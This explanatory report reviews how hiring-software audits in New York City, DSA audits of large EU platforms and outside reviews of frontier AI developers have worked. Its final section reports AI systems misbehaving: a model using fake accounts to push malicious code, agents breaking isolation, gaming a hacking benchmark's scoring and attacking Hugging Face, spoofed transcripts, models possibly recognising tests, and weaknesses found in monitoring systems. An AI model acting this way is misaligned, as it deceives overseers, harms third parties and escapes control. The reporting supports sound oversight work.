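Some auditors and vendors gave tools an overall verdict, which the law does not require. Gerchick and colleagues describe a dashboard that marked every result for a tool in green, although the audit had used only test data. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

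### How the city enforced the law

The city relied on complaints and received very few, likely because applicants seldom know that software has screened them unless the employer tells them. The city also asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type, which applicants are unlikely to know if the employer has illegally failed to send them a notice.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city told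 one caller to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

The agency had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. DLA Piper says the city's reviewers had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

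If all 17 were real violations, the city had missed at least 16 of them. Nobody has established how many were, and the agency declined to investigate them all. A larger problem is how the agency chose the 32 companies. It took them from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so its review left out employers that had published nothing.

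(Both accounts of the Comptroller's audit come from firms with something to sell. DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers on compliance. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carried out a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Such firms gain if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their figures agree with each other.)

The city replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and consult the technology office. But it refused to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint.

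The first part of the reply is weak. An agency that mostly waits for complaints, and whose telephone line fails to pass on three-quarters of them, would have little evidence of non-compliance however common it was. The point about resources is more reasonable, since investigating whether an employer gives a score more weight than a recruiter's opinion requires interviews and internal documents. But limited resources do not explain why the agency did not use its own workbook.

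The city has since increased the agency's budget and staff and given it a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Its commissioner since early 2026, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale expects tougher investigations and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, although pricing and subscriptions are the agency's top priorities. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it does not amend Local Law 144.

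### Whether any employer changed its software

The clearest reported change came from one employer, which told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, in order to comply with the law. This evidence is one company's account of itself, and only 26 of the employers replied. Others may have done the same without saying so. Some may also have kept the software but given its score less weight, in which case the law would no longer apply to them. That change could be a sensible reform or a formality.

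Avoiding the software does not necessarily make hiring fairer either. If the software's impact ratio for women is 0.75 and the recruiters who replace it have a ratio of 0.70, women would do slightly worse after the change. Employers do not have to publish the ratio for their human recruiters, so applicants and researchers cannot make the comparison.

One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients went through something like "the stages of grief" after a bad result, first insisting that they had sent the wrong data and eventually accepting the result. Other auditors said the law had prompted companies to write down how their software worked and discuss it internally for the first time. These effects are plausible and perhaps valuable, but the auditors describing them were selling audit services, and none gave before-and-after figures for a tool.

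Repeat audits should supply those figures. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 and could match 13 of them with a report from 2024. Some of the later reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, so they could not have shown an improvement. Others used newer data but did not indicate whether the vendor had changed the software in the meantime. In several cases the new report had replaced the old one at the same web address, and the researchers could compare the two only because they had saved a copy of the old one.

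### Whether the fault lies in audits or in this law

New York has not really tested whether competent audits make hiring software fairer. A proper test would need audits of most of the software in use, complete data from the employer using it, and someone with the power to act on a bad result. The city's law guaranteed none of these, so its poor record is much better evidence against this kind of mandate than against auditing in general.

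Many of the faults have fairly obvious remedies. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would remove the main excuse for publishing nothing. Gerchick and colleagues would make employers file each audit with the agency before using the software, so the agency could see who had not filed. Groves and colleagues suggest placing duties on vendors, which have the data and can change the software. A city has little power over vendors based elsewhere, so this remedy would suit a state or national government better.

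Adding a pass mark, such as a ban on software with an impact ratio below 0.8, could by itself make matters worse. Employers that now risk embarrassment or a lawsuit would also risk losing their software, so they would have more reason to claim an exemption, pool their data with other employers' or look for a lenient auditor. Fair software would also sometimes fail by chance, because the audits compare 14 combinations of race and sex, some with very few people. A pass mark would probably help only if the city first closed the exemptions and checked the data itself.

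Even under a better law, publishing an honest audit could expose an employer to lawsuits, and worse results would increase the risk. Wright and colleagues raise the possibility of a safe harbour, which would protect employers from liability for what they disclose. That would encourage honest reporting, but if it were too broad, an employer could discriminate openly as long as it published the figures. A narrower version might protect an employer only while it fixed the fault, with a deadline and a second audit to check the fix.

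## What the audit reports on large online platforms in the EU show

The European Union's law requiring audits of large online platforms avoids several faults of New York's law. A company cannot exempt itself by saying how much weight it gives a score, the auditor has to reach a conclusion, and the regulator, the European Commission, can conduct its own investigations and impose large fines. The Commission issued its first fine under the law in December 2025, so outsiders can now compare an auditor's conclusions about a company with a public authority's findings.

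### How the audits work

The Digital Services Act governs how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and recommendations, among other things. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) notes that audited companies must pay for these audits themselves. They also choose their own auditors, and experiments in other industries suggest that this arrangement can make audit results more lenient.

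The first round of reports came out in late 2024 and covered 19 services. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that the large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits. X, formerly Twitter, hired the consultancy FTI Consulting.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Under the text of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a company has one month after any report that is not positive to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations. The auditor cannot force the company to follow a recommendation, but a company that declines one must explain why and list any alternative steps it has taken.

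The European Commission has the power to gather its own evidence and make its own legal findings, whatever the auditor concluded. When it wrote the detailed rules for the audits, it said that the published reports should "offer a comparative basis for public scrutiny".

### Techniques from financial auditing

Most of the auditors worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking matters other than financial accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the five techniques that the standard takes from financial auditing. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform has stopped using teenagers' viewing history to choose their advertisements. Inspection would mean reading the policy and a sample of the code, and observation would mean watching an employee carry out a check. Inquiry means interviewing the staff responsible, and confirmation means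 getting supporting evidence from a third party, such as an advertiser. Re-performance means carrying out the procedure independently, perhaps by opening an account with a stated age of 15 and seeing whether the personalisation switches off.

These techniques suit a ledger or an approval procedure, which will probably work next month as it does today, but platforms constantly retrain their recommendation systems and try out new versions. KPMG acknowledged in its audit of TikTok that it could not get enough evidence to assess every change to these systems during the year. A platform's own explanation of its system may also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

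The five techniques allow an auditor to run hundreds of test accounts, so the standard does not fully explain why the audits tested behaviour so little. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY described its tests of Facebook too abstractly for a reader to know whether it had tried different accounts or routes through the site. In the YouTube audit, EY disclaimed "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned before the first reports appeared that the habits of traditional auditors could weaken the law in this way.

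### How four audits tested the ban on profiling minors

Article 28(2) of the Act forbids platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Profiling means using personal data to predict things like a person's interests. Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok on this ban and two other subjects. The table adds X, using FTI's report, published as X's *Independent Audit* (2024).

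| Platform | Auditor | How the auditor dealt with users' ages |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | Accepted the age that each user had stated |
| YouTube | EY | Said that YouTube told minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving a method or an error rate |
| TikTok | KPMG | Left age detection unexamined, because the Commission was investigating a closely related duty |
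| X | FTI | Noted that X relied on stated ages, so minors might see the advertisements anyway |

EY apparently applied different tests to YouTube and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Under the test for Meta, a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult. EY's reading is defensible, because the same article says that platforms need not collect extra personal data to identify minors. But under that reading, the positive conclusion means only that Meta does not profile users who say they are minors, which is much less than most parents would assume.

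X also relied on stated ages. FTI's conclusion was positive with comments on the advertising ban and negative on the broader duty to protect minors. The two companies' auditors may have asked different questions, so their reports don't necessarily show that Meta was better at keeping such advertisements away from children.

Solarova and colleagues noticed a perverse pattern across the duties they studied. KPMG admitted what it could not establish and gave TikTok worse conclusions, while EY made confident claims with little published support and gave its clients positive conclusions. This may be a coincidence, since they studied only four reports. The published versions also leave out confidential annexes, which may contain the missing methods.

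Solarova and colleagues propose a behavioural audit that would supply evidence the existing reports lack. Automated accounts with the same interests, some with stated ages of 14 to 17 and others of 18 to 25, would use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditor would count the advertisements that matched those interests. But their rule for interpreting the results is wrong. The auditor would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless the younger accounts saw significantly fewer matching advertisements, so an auditor who used too few accounts could wrongly reach that conclusion about a platform that obeys the law. A teenager watching a gaming video may also see an advertisement for games because of the video rather than profiling. The audit also would not show how the platform treats children who lie about their age.

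### What a sample of 25 can show

Auditors cannot read every complaint or removal notice, so they take samples. In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) compared what the first audit reports disclosed about sampling. EY gave the most detail. Its example for anything that happened more than 250 times was a sample of 25. For anything rarer, it sampled 10%, with a minimum of five items. If it found an error in a sample of 25, it tested at least 15 more items.

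If all 25 items are correct, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 11%. If a platform mishandled 5% of users' complaints, a sample of 25 would have about a 28% chance of containing none of the mishandled ones. EY's report on Snapchat used an error margin of 5%, but an auditor would need 59 items without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 5%. The follow-up rule does not lower the 11% limit, since one error in 40 items gives about the same upper bound.

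A sample of 25 is reasonable for an automated step that works the same way every time, such as sending a receipt when somebody reports a post. It is much too small for checking judgements about what a post means, because the errors may be concentrated in a few languages or topics, and 25 items is only about one for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

Most of the other auditors disclosed too little for readers to do even this arithmetic. KPMG took larger random samples where it saw more risk but disclosed less about their size. Deloitte combined statistical sampling with its own judgement but did not say which statistical models it used or when it chose judgement instead. Sekwenz and colleagues found better practice in some of the platforms' own risk assessments. Snapchat, for example, samples content at random every day to estimate how much of it breaks the rules, with a stated margin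 of error of 5 points.

### The auditor's conclusions on X and the Commission's

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists the three duties that X had breached. FTI had audited X's compliance with all three for the year from August 24, 2023.

| Duty | FTI's conclusion, August 2024 | Commission's finding, December 2025 |
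|---|---|---|
| Not to deceive users through the design of the service | Negative | Breach |
| To keep a searchable public record of advertisements | Positive on what the record contained; positive with comments on the search tool | Breach |
| To give researchers access to public data | Positive | Breach |

FTI and the Commission agreed that X had failed on deceptive design, but they identified different failures. FTI criticised X for having no established procedure for spotting manipulative designs, and recommended staff education, focus groups and quality checks. The Commission objected to the blue checkmark, which X could have kept selling even if it had written every procedure FTI asked for. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission fined X EUR 120 million for breaching transparency obligations* explains that anyone can buy the checkmark without a meaningful identity check.

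The widest factual gap concerns X's public record of advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) relies heavily on a study by Paul Bouchaud, a researcher in France, which served as a check on the audit. Bouchaud collected 31,362 advertisements that X had shown to 151 users in France between September 2023 and April 2024, and searched for some of them in the record. Of 11,045 advertisements from large advertisers, the record contained 52.2%. That figure excludes one advertiser whose advertisements were all missing, and including it lowers the figure to about 47%. In a second, random sample of 250 advertisements, the record contained 58%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

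Bouchaud's data come from the year that FTI audited, so timing does not explain why FTI missed this. The Commission ran some of its tests later. In February 2025, for example, it found that X's interface for automated searches was still malfunctioning, but it had found the same problem before. It had also adopted preliminary findings against X on July 12, 2024, six weeks before FTI finished its work.

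FTI and the Commission reached different conclusions partly because they read the law differently. FTI saw that the search tool was impractical, and suggested letting users search several countries at once and shrinking an oversized file of commercial posts. It treated these as improvements to a lawful system. The Commission held that the law requires a tool that is actually searchable and reliable, and found that the same file was too large for ordinary software to open fully and repeated every entry 57 times. X argued that it had made "reasonable efforts", but the Commission replied that this phrase covers the accuracy of the information, not the tool. The Commission also did not accept that X's record gave a web link in place of each advertisement's content, though FTI may have thought a link was enough.

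A record that omits around half of the advertisements is incomplete under any reading of the law. The obvious way to test completeness is to compare what users saw with what the record contained. FTI's summary mentions no such comparison, although Bouchaud managed one from outside the company. X responded with a Mozilla Foundation study that it said confirmed the record's accuracy, but the Commission gave more weight to Bouchaud's method and larger sample.

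The disagreement over researchers' access is partly legal as well. X read the eligibility rules narrowly, such as those on where researchers had to be based, and argued that the Commission had not yet issued guidance. But for about the first ten weeks, X had no defined process for assessing applications. X argued that the lack of a process did not prove it would have mishandled an application. Those weeks also fall within FTI's audit year, and FTI does not explain its positive conclusion in its summary.

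X cited the audit's conclusions in its defence on the advertising record, but the Commission still found a breach. X had relied on what the Commission considered false assurance. Users, advertisers and journalists had no comparable investigation to compare with the audit.

Three duties at one company are not enough to estimate an error rate for auditors in general, particularly as the Commission investigates where it already suspects a breach. The result is worrying because Holznagel and Albert both consider FTI the most critical of the first-round auditors they discuss. Nobody has checked most of the positive conclusions from the other firms in this way.

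### Duties on which auditors gave no conclusion

Many of the duties under investigation cannot be compared in this way because the auditor declined to give a conclusion. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Albert traces the practice to the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, KPMG and Deloitte belong. The group advised auditors that they should often give no conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. The auditors say that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

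One of the omitted duties concerned TikTok's record of advertisements. European Interest's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission later reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over this record. The Commission then accepted TikTok's binding promises to improve, according to *DSA enforcement decision against X and TikTok commitments good news for consumers* (2025), a press release from the European consumer organisation BEUC. The case ended without a final ruling, but TikTok's customers and the public learned about the problem from the regulator, not from the auditor TikTok had paid to look for it.

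The firms' argument is partly reasonable, since professional standards forbid a conclusion without enough evidence and an open investigation suggests that contrary evidence may exist. But an auditor can never rule out that someone else holds contrary evidence. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip these duties, and points out that under the Commission's audit rules, outside indications of a problem should lead to more testing. EY itself said that Meta had cooperated fully and had not limited EY's work. Withholding a conclusion was a choice, since FTI reached conclusions on X despite an open investigation.

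### Whether undefined terms excuse the auditors

The auditors' best defence is that the law does not define some of its key terms. A platform must suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. It must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" to elections, public health and fundamental rights, but there is no agreed way to measure these risks. If an accounting firm sets its own threshold, the Commission may prefer another. EY's contract with Meta therefore excluded opinions on legal interpretation. The Commission's own rules partly support the firms, because they require auditors to base their criteria on information from the company, including its benchmarks.

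Auditors therefore often test whether a company obeys its own reading of the law. Facebook's threshold for "frequently" starts at seven infringements in a year, after which Facebook blocks the user for 24 hours in the country concerned. Holznagel calls this surprisingly lenient, and found no instance in the Facebook audit where EY interpreted the law itself or rejected Meta's interpretation. Publishing the threshold is still useful because regulators and campaigners can now challenge it.

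The defence is fairly strong for systemic risks, at least in the first year. Platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact". Albert describes three audits, each by a different firm, that recommended clearer internal policies on when this rule applies but did not judge whether any launch had needed an assessment. FTI went further in its audit of X, which leaves borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. It faulted X for treating this policy only as a way to reduce risk, when leaving the posts up might also create risk. X declined to act on FTI's recommendations about systemic risks, partly because the Commission might interpret the law differently.

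The defence is weak where the law is specific. The Act lists what the record of advertisements must contain, so counting missing advertisements requires no legal interpretation. An auditor unsure how certain "reasonable certainty" has to be could still report what share of under-age test accounts a platform detected and leave the Commission to decide whether that was enough. Auditors can also sometimes choose a sensible test for a vague term and disclose it, as FTI did when it used readability scores to judge whether X's terms and conditions were plain enough.

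### What changed in the second round

Results looked better in the second round of reports, published in late 2025. KPMG (2026) calculated that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments. These figures add up to 100%, so they leave out the duties on which auditors gave no conclusion, which are the ones the Commission most suspects platforms of breaching. KPMG also audits several of the platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

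The overall opinions barely distinguish one platform from another. Compact (2026) reports that every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion, and that 19 of the 23 services in the second round received a negative overall opinion. This is largely because failing a single duty is enough for a negative overall opinion. A company with a 2% chance of failing each of 75 independent duties would have a 78% chance of receiving one.

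X's audits show why a rise in positive conclusions is hard to interpret. After FTI's critical report, X replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on ten duties under investigation, including all those that the Commission, three months later, found X had breached. BDO reached no negative conclusion on anything else. It still called its overall opinion negative because it had not tested those ten duties.

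At least four of FTI's negative conclusions concerned duties that the Commission was not investigating, including protecting minors and explaining how X recommends posts. BDO's conclusions on all four were positive or positive with comments. X may have corrected the faults, or BDO may have applied an easier standard. Because the auditor also changed, the conclusions alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Only AliExpress and X changed auditors among the 19 services with two rounds of reports, so for the others, comparing the same auditor's tests in both years would be more informative.

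There is little sign that the methods improved at X. BDO used ISAE 3000 and let X interpret the law and set benchmarks, as EY had done with Meta. X also told BDO that no cases had arisen in ten months under 14 duties, including the duty to suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content. BDO therefore checked how X had designed its procedures for these duties but not whether they worked. FTI had referred to such suspensions a year earlier, and X is a large platform, so the absence of any cases deserved an explanation. X may, for example, have suspended these users under its own terms and not counted them as cases under the duty.

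X made some small corrections during the first audit, possibly because of it. Before FTI finished, X had changed its internal documents on data requests to match the law and had added a way to turn off profiling in one more of its recommendation systems. FTI's criticism on systemic risks was more serious, but there X only gave its reasons for refusing to make changes, which was all Article 37 required. The Commission's decision, by contrast, gave X 60 working days to say what it would do about the checkmark and 90 to remedy the breaches on advertising and researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

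## What outside reviews of leading AI developers have found

Outsiders who review frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually have no list of duties to check, unlike auditors under the Digital Services Act. They work by invitation and mostly see what the company agrees to show them. They have still found serious gaps in one company's safety case and explained the behaviour of another company's AI agents in more detail than the company had.

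### Tests, reviews and investigations

A government institute or a non-profit may test a new model before its release. METR, an American non-profit that studies what AI agents can do on their own, published results of such tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These tests are only evaluations, and the company decides whether the results are good enough for release.

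Experts can also disagree about what a result means. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 hacking tasks and internet access, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training might explain the improvement, or the newer models might have recognised that they were being tested.

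Reviews of risk reports come closer to an audit because there is a claim to check and a published conclusion. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR judges whether the argument holds. But Anthropic writes the claim and sets the thresholds, and it can change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists a new threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's rules. METR cannot impose anything on a company whose argument it rejects.

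Investigations after an incident reconstruct what happened and why. They have no pass mark, and in the main example so far, the company chose the period covered and agreed on the questions. METR has been careful about the word "audit", writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* on the Alignment Forum that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

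### Why METR agreed that Anthropic's risk was low

Anthropic's August report covers the models it had on July 15, 2026. One of the report's main subjects is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

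Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed, and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting everything a model does. It made weaker claims about its safeguards, rating a catastrophe as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if a model did have such undetected misalignment. It also acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

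METR staff assessed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal version of the document, and the reviewers describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not change their conclusions.

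The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more than the agreement itself, because a conclusion that rests on limited capability has to be checked again whenever capability grows, while one that rested on proven safeguards might last longer. A customer who heard only that METR agreed would not know that the conclusion needs rechecking. For example, if a model has a 2% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a capable model has a 20% chance of being misaligned enough to try, and the safeguards have a 50% chance of failing,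 the overall risk is 0.2%. If the next model has a 40% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk is 4%, which is 20 times as high.

The internal document also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from publication, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But Anthropic wrote the internal version too, and reviewers who see nothing else have little chance of noticing what the company left out of both.

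The choice of section also limited the review. METR's review of misalignment did not cover chemical and biological weapons, the subject of what The Next Web considers the most serious disclosure in the August report. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but for eleven months, until April 2026, it did not run them on its contractors' conversations with the models, which numbered about 133 million.

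### What Anthropic changed

The clearest documented changes came with METR's earlier reviews. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used internally. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that people answer such questions unreliably. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

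On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Anthropic released the model: METR's own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. A reviewer working before the release would have had a weaker basis for agreeing, because the public would not yet have used the model.

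METR published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. In both cases, Anthropic changed its written argument. Such changes may make later reports more careful, but improving the argument does not by itself make a model safer.

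METR has also attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents, which gives the companies more specific problems to fix. In March, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a similar three-week test at OpenAI had also found several. METR carried out that test with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

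Preparing for METR's review led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed, before METR had examined anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company came across a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

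Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This search is less reassuring than you might expect from its size, because Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The original case is a good example of a company finding a fault because an outsider was about to look. The account is Anthropic's own, but a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake.

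Some of the improvements from that summer did not result from METR's review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company had already made by August 31, when the review was still only planned. The incidents and the publicity about them are enough to explain those changes.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and was supposed to keep each agent isolated from the others. Some of the agents found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate.

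Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises for six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice when the first data proved insufficient. It limited them mostly to events between July 7 and July 13. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators took no payment. OpenAI covered the cost of the AI models they used to read the records, about $400,000 at its public prices. It could also redact the report. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they pointed out.

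About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Only one or two agents were earlier believed to be responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, stresses that each agent had its own exercise, rather than a part in a shared task, and set it aside to help the others. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

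Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that the agents had a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, since they already had a way to get the answers.

The outside report went well beyond OpenAI's own account. OpenAI had disclosed the message board in early August, but its technical report ran to 37 pages and the outside one to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reports differed in scope, though. OpenAI's covered the whole sequence of events, including the days before and after the attack, while the outside one concentrated on how the agents cooperated.

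The investigators' evidence had weaknesses that more days on site would not have fixed. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. About 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the transcripts did not always show what an agent had actually done. The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read it, including one that had played a minor part in the incident.

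At least once, this led to a misleading summary. An agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. One AI model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second model flagged the summary as possibly exaggerating the problem. The investigators found no sign that either model had done this on purpose.

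Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the value of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One objected that the seven agreed questions left out why the behaviour had arisen and whether it was part of a wider pattern. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the same investigators next time. A third thought the report was much better than having only OpenAI's version.

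All three have a point. The report is good evidence about what the agents did, since OpenAI had no obvious interest in letting outsiders describe an attack by 700 agents. It is poor evidence about OpenAI itself, which Fortune reports did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. An auditor would have asked which of OpenAI's rules should have caught the agents and whether the company had followed them.

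It is hard to attribute any change at OpenAI to the investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the outside assessment "informed its own analysis", and the company announced improvements to its training, supervision and security. But it announced them at the same time as the investigators' findings were published, and it had also taken advice from CrowdStrike, a security company. OpenAI had shut down the main model in July, before the investigators published anything.

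METR had already proposed a more regular system in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, companies would log all such incidents, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. Among other things, the researchers would ask how training and working conditions had produced the agents' motives, a question that OpenAI's terms had excluded.

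### More access and more redaction

Anthropic has since given outside reviewers more access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

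Two reports from November show what greater access can add. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had Anthropic's private report and much other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. This is closer to an audit finding than anything in the October review because it compares the models with a stated criterion, though METR did not conclude that the models had crossed the threshold.

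Readers cannot check how METR reached its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and to state that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different team might have interpreted it differently.

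The two reviews show a trade-off between how much reviewers can see and how much readers can check. The October reviewers saw little, and Anthropic removed nothing from what they wrote. The November assessors saw much more, but readers have to take more of their reasoning on trust and, where they cannot judge the evidence, have to judge the assessors instead.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that it is, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its office building also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

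The criticism of METR's authority is right, and nothing in the October announcement resolves it. The criticism of its independence is harder to reconcile with what METR has published. METR has repeatedly told Anthropic that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic has let METR publish that. But METR has so far agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, so nobody knows what either would do if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

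### Four levels of assurance

Outside reviews differ so much in depth that a reader learns very little from the word "independent". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and an auditor would state the level of a review alongside its conclusion.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the conclusion can cover | Whether it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, as the best of current practice |
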